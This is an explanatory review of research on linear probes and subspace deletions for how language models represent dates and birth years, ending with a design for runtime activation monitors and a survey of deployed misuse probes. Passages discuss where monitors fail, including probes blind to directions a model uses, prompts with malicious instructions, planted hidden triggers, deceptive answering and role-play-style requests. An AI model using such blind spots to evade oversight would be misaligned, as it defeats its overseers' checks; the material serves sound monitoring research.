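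|---|---|
| Subspace found by the search | 42 |
| Top four principal components | 18.5 |
| Four directions from mean projection | 18.5 |
| 50 date-related features from a sparse autoencoder | 11.5 |
| Date probe's subspace | 0.6 |
| Random four-dimensional subspaces (average) | 0.04 |
| Four directions from INLP | 0 |
| Four directions from LEACE | −1 (a gain) |

The search gave similar results in three other models:

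| Model | Normal accuracy | Searched subspace deleted | Random subspaces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

These replications cover only half of the contrast, because the paper does not report the other three models' accuracy after deleting the date probe's subspace.

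Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the full comparison on two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B. In one, the model had to add two single-digit numbers. In the other, it had to find the final position on a number line from a starting position and a number of steps forward.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Probe's subspace deleted | Searched subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Number line | 20% | 26% | 0% |

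These tests were small, with 25 addition prompts and 60 number-line prompts. The probes' R² was 1.0 on both tasks, but a probe with 2,304 weights can fit almost any labels on so few prompts. The search could adjust even more numbers, 9,216, and the supplement describes no separate test prompts for these tasks. The researchers dropped a third task, naming capital cities, because the model got every question wrong.

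### Month steps

The researchers examined Gemma 2 2B's attention heads to find out how the model counts days. The weight a head gives an earlier token depends on the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. For each head, they calculated this dot product for every pair of days in the year, then averaged the results for pairs the same number of days apart. The averages for a head that links dates one month apart should peak at about 30 days.

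Of the 208 heads, 24 had strong peaks, mostly at 30 and 61 days in either direction. None clustered at seven days. Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the model covers long intervals in steps of one and two months. From March 15, for example, steps of 61 and 30 days lead to June 14, and another 8 days lead to June 22. They also propose that MLPs in later layers turn calendar positions into durations. Deleting the ten strongest heads together lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, while deleting any one of them had no effect.

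The peaks may have a simpler explanation, which is that the head merely matches day numbers. Dates with the same day number, such as March 15 and April 15, are about 30 days apart, or 61 if they are two months apart, so matching them would produce the same peaks. The paper's control, which shuffles the dates, doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also separates the matching day numbers.

The supplement is also inconsistent about where these heads are. One part places most of them in layers 3 to 9 and none after layer 15, but another lists heads in layers 20 and 23 to 25 among the ten strongest. A second method, which estimates each head's effect on the answer, gave an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.035).

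### Dates in an untrained network

Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Pythia-1.4B at eight points in its training. The probe already had an R² of 0.956 before training, when the model's weights were random, and R² rose only to 0.998 by the end of training.

An untrained network gives each token its own random list of numbers, so a probe can recognise the word "March" and learn where March belongs on the circle. The score of 0.956 is slightly below the highest score a probe could get from the month alone, so it reflects the text of the prompt, not anything the network has learned about calendars.

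Training changed how the network arranged the dates. An index of how well the similarity between dates follows a yearly cycle rose from 0.002 to 0.063, but the number of heads with month-step peaks fell from 133 to 62. The researchers call the early peaks spurious, which adds to the doubt about the peaks in trained models.

### The angle between two subspaces

The researchers also measured how far the probe's subspace lies from the searched one. Two subspaces of k dimensions have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. The paper calls their average the readout–mediator angle, where "readout" refers to the probe and "mediator" to the searched subspace.

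To calculate the angles, choose k perpendicular unit vectors in each subspace, u_1 to u_k and m_1 to m_k, and arrange the dot products u_i·m_j in a k-by-k matrix. The singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the principal angles. Since the squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries:

cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k = Σ (u_i·m_j)²

The sum on the right runs over all k² pairs. The value expected for two random subspaces follows from this:

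1. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, each squared entry is 1/d on average.
2. We can choose the axes so that m_j is one of them, so (u_i·m_j)² is also 1/d on average.
3. The k² pairs add up to k²/d on average. Dividing by the k angles gives an average cos² of k/d.

The typical angle between two random subspaces is therefore:

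θ = arccos √(k/d)

With k = 2 and d = 2304, √(k/d) is 0.0295 and the angle is 88.3°. With k = 4 it is 87.6°. (The true average is slightly larger, about 88.6° for k = 2, because the formula uses the root-mean-square cosine.)

In Gemma 2 2B, the measured angle was 88.3° for two dimensions, 87.9° for four and 86.7° for six. The date probe was therefore no closer to the searched subspace than a random subspace would be.

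### Why a right angle proves little

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two small subspaces chosen independently are almost always nearly perpendicular. Subspaces that a model uses together can be nearly perpendicular too. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers, it encodes their sizes along two nearly perpendicular directions and depends on both.

The baselines in Gemma 2 2B give another example. The top four principal components were 86.7° from the searched subspace, yet deleting them lowered performance by 18.5 points. A theorem in the paper limits the damage a deletion can do when this angle is large, but it assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. In the data used to check this assumption, most of the variance lay in about a dozen directions. Deleting even a small overlap with the searched subspace can then do a lot of damage if the overlap lies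 where activations vary most.

A small angle is much more informative. For example, the angle between the DAS direction and the birth-year probe that Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues chose by intervention is 26.3°, whereas the formula gives 89.1° for random directions in that model.

Fadnavis and colleagues recognise that the angle alone doesn't show whether the model uses a direction. They therefore pair it with the ratio of two losses in accuracy:

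damage ratio = (points lost by deleting the chosen subspace) / (average points lost by deleting random subspaces)

For the searched subspace, this ratio is 42/0.04, or 1,050. The paper's theory predicts a ratio of about d/k, or 576, because a random four-dimensional subspace captures on average 4/2304 of the squared length of any given vector. But the theory applies to squared changes in a smooth output, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

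The ratio of 1,050 is also very unstable. Deleting random subspaces lowered accuracy by an average of 0.04 points, which is a net loss of one correct answer in 2,500 attempts (100 test questions for each of 25 subspaces). Two more lost answers would have cut the ratio to 350. In the two largest models, random deletions changed nothing, so the ratio has no finite value. The supplement recommends the plain difference of 42 points as more robust.

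Random subspaces are a weak baseline. Deleting the searched subspace removed 19.4 percent of an activation's length on average, compared with 4.1 percent for a random subspace of the same size, so some of the extra damage may come from making a larger change. The principal components are a better comparison because they also capture a lot of variance. Deleting the searched subspace did only about twice as much damage as deleting them.

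### What the search optimised

DAS found the birth-year direction by optimizing for swaps that produced the predicted answer. Fadnavis and colleagues instead deleted a subspace and adjusted it according to the model's loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer.

The search must have maximised this loss, as the supplement's list of notation says, although the main text says it minimised it. Minimising the loss would find directions the model can do without, and deleting those would not reduce accuracy to zero. The search therefore looked for the deletion that most reliably prevented the correct answer. Deleting a subspace can do that even if the subspace doesn't encode a date, for example if it encodes the fact that the next word should be a number.

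Several results point to a failure of this kind:

- After the deletion, Gemma 2 2B no longer began its answers with a number at all. A model that had only lost track of the dates should still have given some number of days.
- The loss rose by about 69. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 possible answers would have a loss of 5.9, and one that spread it over its whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5. The deletion therefore pushed the model away from the correct answer much more strongly than ignorance would.
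- The sparse-autoencoder features closest to the searched subspace respond to "is" and other forms of "to be". The prompts ended with "is", and that token had one of the largest shares of its activation in the subspace.
- Deleting the four directions one at a time raised the loss by a total of 1.16, while deleting them together raised it by 68.8. The researchers conclude that the directions work as a unit. The jump might also mean that the full deletion pushed the activations so far outside their normal range that the model broke down.

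However, deleting the subspace left accuracy at 100 percent on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions. On 80 questions about how many items remain after some are taken away, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 27.5 percent. The token embeddings closest to the subspace include those for January, February and March. On reworded duration questions, the deletion cut accuracy from 17.5 to 8.5 percent. The deletion therefore seems to affect something that duration questions depend on, though part of the effect seems specific to one wording.

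Five searches from different starting points in Gemma 2 2B gave similar four-dimensional subspaces, which suggests the result is stable. It looks less stable in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the 8- and 12-dimensional subspaces had no direction within 18 degrees of any direction in the four-dimensional one, and deleting them did less damage. If the model had one essential four-dimensional subspace, a search for a larger one should find a subspace that contains it. Deleting any of several different subspaces may therefore break the same behavior.

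A better test of whether the subspace encodes dates would be to replace its coordinates at "March 15th" with those from "April 15th" and see whether the answer changes from 99 to 68. The closest experiment in the paper moved date coordinates from Gemma 2 2B into Qwen 2.5 1.5B after a deletion had lowered Qwen's accuracy. The transfer restored only 2.9 percent of the lost accuracy, which was not significantly more than a transfer with shuffled dates restored.

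### Could the model still read the dates?

The refit objection, that deleting a probe's directions can leave the quantity in the activations, applies strongly here. At layer 1, much of the activation at the word "March" still identifies the word itself. The activations for twelve months can differ along up to 11 independent directions, so deleting two of them probably leaves the months easy to tell apart. The paper doesn't report fitting a new probe after the deletion.

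INLP and LEACE should answer the objection, because both aim to erase everything a linear probe could read. But four rounds of INLP may not have been enough. In the networks that *Refit the Probe* studied, complete erasure often took dozens of directions, and the paper on dates doesn't report whether new probes could still read the dates after the fourth round.

LEACE guarantees complete linear erasure only for the chosen target and the data used to fit it. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted it to the day of the year using the probe's prompts, so the guarantee does not extend to duration questions, which each contain two dates. The model could also use differences between months that don't follow the day of the year.

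One supplement lists mean projection, which deletes directions along which the average activations of different classes differ, among the erasure methods for day of the year, and another reports that it caused an 18.5-point drop. But the paper's conclusion that erasing readable information has no effect mentions only INLP and LEACE. The variance that mean projection removes may explain why its result differs from theirs, since removing the top principal components caused exactly the same drop. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that none of the readable date information matters.

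*Refit the Probe* also treats a small loss from deleting a probe's subspace as uninterpretable if activations have less than three times as much energy (squared length) along the probe's direction as along a random one. The probe in Gemma 2 2B fails this check, because its subspace held 3.1 percent of an activation's length, less than the 4.1 percent in a random subspace. The paper warns that standardising the activations before fitting can cause this problem, because converting the weights back enlarges those on entries that barely vary. Fadnavis and colleagues' probe also uses scaled activations.

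It is also unclear which tokens the deletions covered. The pseudocode does not limit them to particular tokens, but an implementation note mentions "the pre-token position", which may mean the last token before the answer. If the researchers edited only that token, the date information was still present at the date tokens, where attention heads in later layers could read it.

The deletion suggests that the model's answers depend little on the ordinary variation the probe reads at layer 1. But it doesn't rule out that the model uses the dates, or some direction from which they can be read.

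### The choice of layer and the low accuracy

The paper opens with a probe at layer 20 (R² = 0.996), but the researchers made their deletions at layer 1. They say they chose layer 1 because probe accuracy peaked there, although their table gives a slightly higher score at layer 3 (0.995, against 0.993 at layer 1). Their estimate of how much each layer's attention heads affect the answer peaked at layer 24 and was less than a tenth as high at layer 1.

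The searched subspace comes from layer 1, where only two layers have run, so it is more likely to hold inputs to the model's count of the days than the count itself. According to the supplement, the probe and this subspace are nearly perpendicular at every layer, but that comparison uses probes from all 26 layers and only the one subspace found at layer 1. A fair test would need a new search at each layer.

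Another problem is Gemma 2 2B's low starting accuracy. It got more than half of the duration questions wrong, so it may often have been estimating or guessing. The scoring may also have been lenient. One supplement refers to reading an integer from the first token of the answer, and Gemma 2 writes numbers one digit at a time. If the scoring checked only the first digit, a model that always answered "1" would be right for about 38 percent of randomly chosen pairs of dates. Using a stronger model and checking the full answer would better test how models count days.

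### Why dates gave 88° and birth years gave 26°

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that the directions a probe can read and the directions a model uses should usually differ. In their derivation, the best direction for a probe depends on how the activations vary with the date, while the most damaging direction to delete depends on how sensitive the output is to each direction, so the two need not match.

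As a test, they found the directions in which small changes most affected the loss on the correct answer. These directions were 85.3° from the searched subspace and 88.9° from the probe, compared with about 88° expected by chance. This fits the argument, though the differences are small.

The argument doesn't show that the two directions must differ, either. Training can lead a model to use a direction along which a quantity varies strongly, and this seems to have happened with birth years. The derivation also uses the formula for an ordinary least-squares probe, the kind that Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues found to be almost useless for interventions.

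The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Days between dates | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-2-7B |
| Quantity | Stated dates | A stored year |
| Task | Count the days | Complete the year |
| Layer | 1, chosen for probe accuracy | 8, chosen for intervention effect |
| Ridge penalty | 1, in the tests that report it | 10,000, chosen for intervention effect |
| What the search rewarded | Damage from deletion | The right answer after a swap |
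| Angle | 88° | 26.3° |
| Angle expected by chance | About 88° | 89.1° |

The probe's target is unlikely to be the cause. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried probes for the month, season, quarter and day of the week, and several non-linear probes. All were close to the chance angle from the searched subspace. But they used the same subspace and layer for every comparison, so the layer or the search could still be the cause.

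The penalty can have a large effect, since without one the birth-year probe was almost perpendicular to the DAS direction. The two penalties in the table aren't directly comparable, because the activations have different scales, but the low variance along the date probe is typical of a penalty that is too weak. Even a stronger penalty might not have brought the probe close to the searched subspace. It would move the probe towards the directions that covary most with the date, which LEACE also uses. LEACE's subspace overlapped the searched one about three times as much as expected by chance, but the angle between them was still 86.8°.

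The most important difference is probably how the two searches chose directions. The birth-year search rewarded directions that carried a particular year from one person to another, so it favored the same information as the probe. The search on duration questions rewarded damage of any kind. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to run both searches on both tasks, at several layers and with a range of penalties.

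Other evidence suggests that readable date information can matter to a model's reasoning. It comes from *shape happens*, an earlier version of Tiblias and colleagues' study comparing layouts for dates. Adding noise to the subspaces that held those layouts reduced accuracy on temporal reasoning, while noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. The subspaces weren't chosen for how much damage the noise would cause, but they may still have been more sensitive than random ones for reasons unrelated to dates.

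*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by how well linear probes can read days, months and years from their activations. In widely used languages such as English and Chinese, models with more readable dates were better at date arithmetic and other temporal tasks, and the correlation was generally strongest for years. This correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention would be, because a better model may have more readable dates and more accurate answers for separate reasons.

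### The warning about monitors

Fadnavis and colleagues warn that a monitor can "report high confidence on a direction the model has silently abandoned". If the model's calculation goes wrong in directions the probe doesn't read, the reading may stay correct while the answer changes. With full access to the activations, the researchers could make the probe's reading disagree with the subspace they think the model computes with.

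They also trained a mock safety monitor to predict whether the model's loss on a duration question would be above or below the median. It was right 66 percent of the time and had an AUC of 0.76. Its direction was 88.4° from the searched subspace, so the researchers conclude that it has the same blind spot. But it predicted the model's difficulty better than chance, so a monitor can be useful even if its direction is nearly perpendicular to that subspace.

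Deleting the searched subspace did have some effect on the date probe, shifting its reading by 16.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for random subspaces. Another test found no mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, between the probe's reading and the length of the activation's projection onto the searched subspace. But that length also carried no detectable information about the date, so the test cannot show whether the probe misses date information in the subspace's separate coordinates.

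An alternative monitor measures how far an activation at a date lies from the subspace that best fits the average activations for all 365 days. In a test on 979 questions about intervals in synthetic and real medical texts, Gemma 2 2B came within 20 percent of the right number of days on only 3 to 10 percent of the questions, depending on the source. The distance identified wrong answers with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.67 for the model's uncertainty over its ten most likely next tokens. The difference was not statistically significant.

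The paper describes this distance as derived from the searched subspace, but its algorithm computes the distance from the principal components of the average activations for each date. The monitor that gave some warning of errors therefore used the readable variation between dates, not the subspace the researchers identified with the model's counting.

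## Building a runtime monitor from a number direction

Researchers have published most of the parts needed to monitor a model's answers to questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", but none of the experiments described so far is a complete monitor. The design below combines these parts for birth years in Llama-2-7B, the case with the strongest evidence that a model uses a number direction. Figures without a source are illustrative.

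### Where to read

The monitor reads a birth year at the last token of each name. Choosing the layer where swaps have the largest effect is safer than choosing the layer with the most accurate probe. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, swaps had the largest effect at layer 8.

A monitor could also read several layers at once. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fitted a probe to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and combined the results in a second predictor. On two tests for invented content, the best combination was right 93.8 and 84.6 percent of the time, against 92.8 and 82.0 percent for the best single layer. On two smaller tests, the differences were within the spread between runs. A number monitor built this way would need a swap test at every layer it reads, which seems like a lot of extra work for a gain of one to three points in accuracy.

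Probes for harmful text also have to combine activations across tokens, because the harm can appear anywhere in the text. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) found that, in a version of ChatGPT-4o, averaging activations over a passage did much worse than using only the last token's activations. A number monitor doesn't have to combine tokens, but it needs another component to recognise comparison questions and find the two names in them.

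Tillman and Mossing got better results by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probing the activations on that question. This needed fewer labelled examples but required the model to process the passage again. For a number monitor, the model could similarly be given the question "In what year was Messi born?" in a separate run. The reply would show the year the model recalls when asked directly, but the model may have used a different year, or none, in the comparison.

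### Fitting and calibrating the probe

The probe should predict the year the model gives for each person, as Heinzerling and Inui's probes did. Ridge regression is a reasonable method if the penalty is chosen based on the results of interventions.

The next step is to calibrate the readings on people who were not used to fit the probe. A heavy penalty crowds the readings around the average year, while an overfitted probe spreads them too widely. Fitting a straight line from the readings to the stated years corrects both problems. If the line's slope is 1.25, a 40-year gap between two raw readings becomes 50 years after calibration. The standard deviation of the remaining errors, σ, measures how precise the calibrated readings are.

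### From two readings to a comparison

Let d be the second person's calibrated reading minus the first person's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the first person was born earlier is:

P = Φ(d / (σ√2))

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. The table assumes that the birth years are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 50 years.

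| Probe's R² | Typical error, σ | Gap needed for 95 percent confidence | Random pairs with such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 22 years | 52 years | 41% |
| 0.91 | 15 years | 35 years | 61% |

Even the better probe could not give a confident prediction for two in five pairs. For Cristiano and Messi, readings exactly two years apart would give only a 54 percent probability that their order is correct. Ordering them with 95 percent confidence would require a typical error below 0.9 years, or an R² of about 0.9997.

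The monitor then compares its prediction with the model's answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built an error detector of this kind for addition. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B to add two three-digit numbers and read the activation at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, another predicted the first digit of the right answer, and the detector reported an error if the two digits differed. Another version used one small network to predict directly whether the model would be right. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most versions were more than 90 percent accurate when they used activations from the last layers.

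A plain linear probe for the digit failed at every layer. Probes that read an angle, or that gave each digit its own weights, reached about 92 percent accuracy. This pattern is expected if the digits lie on a circle. A monitor for sums would therefore need a different kind of probe from a monitor for birth years.

The model's late layers probably contain partial information about the right sum, even when the model gives a wrong one. The activations also contain the two numbers being added, so the probe for the right answer might have done the addition itself, but then it should have succeeded earlier. Sun and colleagues could read the two numbers' digits at layer 5 with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, while the right sum became readable only much later. *The Validation Gap* (2025) likewise argues that models can compute arithmetic yet fail to validate it, so an outside check could help.

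### Setting the threshold

Suppose that 2 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and that a monitor flags 95 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong and the monitor flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 right answers. Only 190 of the 680 flags, or 28 percent, point to a real error. In general:

share of flags that are right = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

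Here b is the share of answers that are wrong, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Wrong answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 680 | 28% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 288 | 66% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 258 | 62% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 2,300 | 83% |

When errors are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 1 percent more than doubles that share, even if the monitor then detects only 80 percent of errors.

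Developers of misuse probes have set the alarm threshold in two ways. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead set the threshold of their probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless records. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text.

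### What a flag triggers

A flag could trigger a warning, a database lookup or a check by a second model. Kramár and colleagues tested a second-model check. They used the probe's result when its score fell below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A number monitor could similarly look up both birth years whenever P is between 5 and 95 percent.

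Asking the model to try again takes less work but may correct few errors. Sun and colleagues ran their detector on 685 written steps from school word problems, and it flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. When they told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. It corrected fewer when the wording was stronger.

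The detector's 89 percent precision also depended on the dataset having many wrong steps. If half of the 685 steps were wrong, the detector caught about 52 percent of the wrong steps and flagged about 6 percent of the correct ones. At the same rates, if only 2 percent of steps were wrong, about 14 percent of its flags would be correct.

A calculator could check every step of a sum in a fixed format without any probe, and a database could check many comparisons of birth years. A monitor that reads activations is most useful where no such external check exists, or where the developer wants to know how the model reached its answer.

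### Presence, agreement and reliance

A number monitor can produce three signals: whether it can read the stored years, whether their order agrees with the answer, and whether a swap that reverses their order would change the answer. The table shows what each signal would be if the probe and the swaps worked perfectly.

| How the model answered | Both years readable | Order agrees with answer | Swap changes answer |
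|---|---|---|---|
| Compared two correct years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compared two years, one of them wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chose the more famous person and was right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chose the more famous person and was wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Had never learned one of the years and guessed | No | Unknown | No |

Only the swap distinguishes a model that compared the years from one that got the same answer by a shortcut. Presence and agreement describe a single run, and both can hold even when the years have no effect on the answer. Reliance depends on what the model would have answered if the years had been different, so measuring it requires a second run with different years. A model can rely on a wrong year, so reliance does not show that the answer is right.

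A yes-or-no result would miss small effects, so it is better to measure the model's preference, m, which is its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". When the stored years favor "Yes":

reliance = m after a swap that keeps the order − m after a swap that reverses it

For the question about Popper and García Márquez, the two swaps could give Popper the coordinates of von Bülow (1830) and Harvey (1957). If m is 1.8 after the first swap and −1.1 after the second, reliance is 2.9. For a model that chose by fame, m might be 1.9 and 1.8, so reliance would be 0.1. Subtracting the second value of m from the first cancels any shift towards "Yes" or "No" that both swaps cause. But the score measures reliance on only one direction, so a low value could mean that the model read the year from another copy.

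### What a swap costs

Reading two coordinates in Llama-2-7B takes about 8,000 multiplications, roughly a millionth of what the model does to process one token. Alfano and colleagues tested a much larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, while the model was serving 64 users. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6 percent.

A swap takes far more computation because the model has to run again. The developer can store other people's coordinates in advance, and the new run can reuse everything before the edit. But an edit at layer 8 of 32 still means repeating three quarters of the layers for every token from the name onwards. Testing both names with two swaps each could therefore take as much computation as reading the question three more times. That may be acceptable for a medical or legal question but not for every message in a popular chatbot.

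A developer could instead run the swaps in advance and use the results to train a cheap monitor:

1. Collect several thousand comparison questions in many wordings.
2. Run the swaps on each question and record its reliance score.
3. Fit a probe that predicts this score from the unedited activations.
4. Test the probe on new people, new wordings and pairs with small gaps.
5. In deployment, run the probe on every question and the swaps on a random 1 percent.

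If each set of swaps requires three readings of the question, the random checks add about 3 percent to the compute used for reading. The checks are needed because the probe only predicts reliance. For instance, it might learn that models tend to compare years for well-known people, and then make a wrong prediction for a well-known pair where the model used a shortcut.

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* are a precedent for step 3. The table separates published results from the illustrative parts of this design.

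| Part of the monitor | Closest published result | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A birth-year direction tested by swaps | Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues, for the year a model states | Swaps with predicted effects on a comparison |
| A comparison made from two readings | Yuchi and colleagues, for numbers in the prompt | The same for remembered years, with a calibrated probability |
| An error flag when two readings disagree | Sun and colleagues, for sums | The same for comparisons |
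| A threshold and a second check | Kramár and colleagues, for cyberattack requests | Database lookups for uncertain pairs |
| A reliance score for each live question | Swaps run offline in experiments | The whole step |
| A cheap monitor trained on swap results | Probes that predict whether a copied activation will work | Reliance scores as labels |

### What existing monitors read

Anthropic's CC++, published in 2026, is a defense against misuse, like Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini. According to Alfano and colleagues, CC++ uses a linear probe on the current token, with a more accurate language-model classifier as a second stage. The probe for Beam covers both harmful requests and harmful actions by the model. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, counting every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked.

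All of these probes classify text as harmful or harmless, and none reads a numeric quantity. None of the studies of number directions described here reports a deployed monitor. The success of misuse probes shows that reading activations during use is practical, but it is weak evidence that a number probe would be accurate enough, because misuse probes don't have to make distinctions as fine as 1985 versus 1987.

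*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) is closer in purpose to a runtime monitor. Its probes decode simple facts from a model's activations. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they recover that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. Separate probes identify the names and the jobs, and the method matches them using a subspace in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". A number monitor would need a similar way to match people with years if a prompt listed several of each.

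The 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States* reports that its probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their readings matched the text in three situations where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained malicious instructions, when training had planted a hidden trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced the answer. In each case, the disagreement between the readings and the answer would have been a good reason to flag the answer. The tests covered a fixed list of possible facts, and a year has many more possible values than a short list of jobs.

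### Whether safety probes read what drives behavior

Developers may want to use the same direction to detect a property, to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, and to suppress the property by removing the direction. A direction that works for one of these uses can fail for another.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B with an AUC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly small changes in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

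The researchers removed different sets of 16 features and, for comparison, the probe's whole direction:

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features ranked highly in both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |
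| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | Not reported |

The probe's direction clearly affects the model, but a feature's alignment with that direction is a poor guide to whether the feature matters, because alignment ignores how active the feature is. The features in the first row did better because the researchers chose them by both alignment and activity. The weights of least-squares probes for birth year are similarly misleading.

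Tiwari and colleagues take the way the answers changed as further evidence that the shared features control the output. In one test, removing those features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". But the model had said "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most changes had to be from "True" to "False". Removing the features changed about 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones. A general push towards "False" would produce the same pattern, even if the features had nothing to do with truth.

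They left logistic regression out of the main analysis because its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty. The probe was at least 98 percent accurate on its training data at every penalty they tried. Yet when they compared the top 30 features under the strongest penalty with the top 30 under no penalty, only 7 percent of the features on either list were on both.

A signal can also be readable without giving useful control over a numeric answer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked Gemma 3 4B to choose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs after a gain or loss that was either settled or still open. A direction at layer 18 distinguished settled from open outcomes on new prompts. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing them the opposite way also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was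 zero in every case.

This doesn't prove that the model ignores whether an outcome is settled. When asked directly, the unedited model was right only 52 percent of the time, and an edit along a similar direction hardly changed its accuracy. The model may not have understood the distinction well enough for any edit to show whether the model uses it.

### New wording and new notation

A probe can learn the style of its training prompts instead of the property it is meant to detect. Karlekar and colleagues showed this with a probe for harmful requests in Gemma 2B. In the training data, 95 percent of the harmful requests used an indirect style, such as role-play, and 95 percent of the harmless ones were direct. An ordinary logistic probe was 94.5 percent accurate on new prompts with the same mix. Its accuracy fell to 70.8 percent when the styles were balanced and to 46.5 percent when the mix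 was reversed.

To fix this, they split each direction into a part shared by all contexts and a perpendicular part specific to each context. The shared part alone was 91.0, 86.8 and 81.5 percent accurate on the same three tests. It was slightly less accurate where nothing had changed, but much more accurate where something had changed. On a dataset from another source, it scored 79.7 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for the logistic probe.

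A birth-year probe could fail in the same way. If most of the athletes in its training data were born after 1950 and most of the composers before 1900, it might predict birth year from profession. The developer could treat professions, question wordings and languages as separate contexts and look for a direction they share. Numbers written in a new notation need separate tests, since probes for decimals did badly on scientific notation.

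Dates are a further problem because models split them into tokens differently. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of October 27, 1606, written as 10271606. OLMo splits it into 10, 27, 16 and 06. Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06, so its middle token joins the last digit of the day to the first two digits of the year. A monitor that relies on the year having its own token would fail. It would have to read the activations at the last token of the date, in a layer where the model has combined the pieces.

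Bhatia and colleagues measure the problem with a fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × N + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokens break up the year, month or day, and D is 1 if the separators are lost. N is the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how much the tokens differ from an ideal split into year, month and day. The average ratio was 0.15 for OLMo, 0.29 for Llama 3 and 0.63 for Llama 2. Heavy fragmentation was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as those far in the past or future.

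They also fitted probes to four sizes of Qwen2.5 to detect whether two differently written dates were the same. The probes could detect this at earlier layers in the larger models. A layer that works for a monitor on a large model may therefore be too early on a smaller one, even if both models split dates into the same tokens.

The effect of splitting also depends on the language. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, splitting was the stronger predictor of errors in languages with little training data. One tokenizer breaks the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. In widely used languages, models often performed well even when each digit was a separate token. A monitor tested only in English could therefore seem more robust than it is.

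### Long conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. These are results for some of their probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier:

| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
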